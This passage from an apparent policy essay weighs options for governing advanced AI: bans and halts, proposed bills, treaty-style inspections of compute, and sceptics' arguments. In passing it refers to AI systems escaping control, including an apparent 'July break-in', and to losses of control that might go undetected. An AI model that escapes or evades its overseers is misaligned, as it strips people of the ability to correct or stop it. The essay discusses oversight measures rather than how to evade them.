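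The case for limits or a halt rests on that weakness. If a mistake may be irreversible, the only safe time to act is before anyone builds the system. A rule that bound every company would also remove the excuse that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. Several of those companies now say they would welcome a slowdown, and Stanciuc reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk backed one in September. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence, and some nonprofits have asked a court to halt more capable models. A milder 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they had joined a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would not have stopped OpenAI's test, because it applies at deployment.

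A halt would delay medicines and other benefits, and it would be hard to enforce between rivals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. An AI agreement could also use inspections, because training the most capable models takes large data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can find. But developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a limit on computing power that works today would need regular tightening.

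Others think the evidence is too weak to justify either course. Their best argument is that emergency powers and bans are sure to have drawbacks, while the danger remains uncertain. Officials who prepare for a rogue superintelligence have less time for fraud, ordinary hacking and other harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against taking resources from better-documented risks.

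But they do not recommend doing nothing. They point out that the most severe losses of control might leave no incident that anyone could detect or recover from, so regulators who wait for the usual kind of proof may never get it. The sceptics' argument is strong against an immediate and indefinite halt, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small, but weak against a duty to report escapes within days, an official who can order a brief shutdown, and a hotline staffed in Beijing. These measures impose little burden, and the July break-in justifies them even if no system ever escapes permanently.

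Agreed limits are harder to justify on present evidence, but governments can't improvise them in an emergency, because inspectors need training and rivals need time to learn whether they can trust each other's figures. So even a government that is unsure whether it will ever want a halt has good reason to develop ways to verify one.
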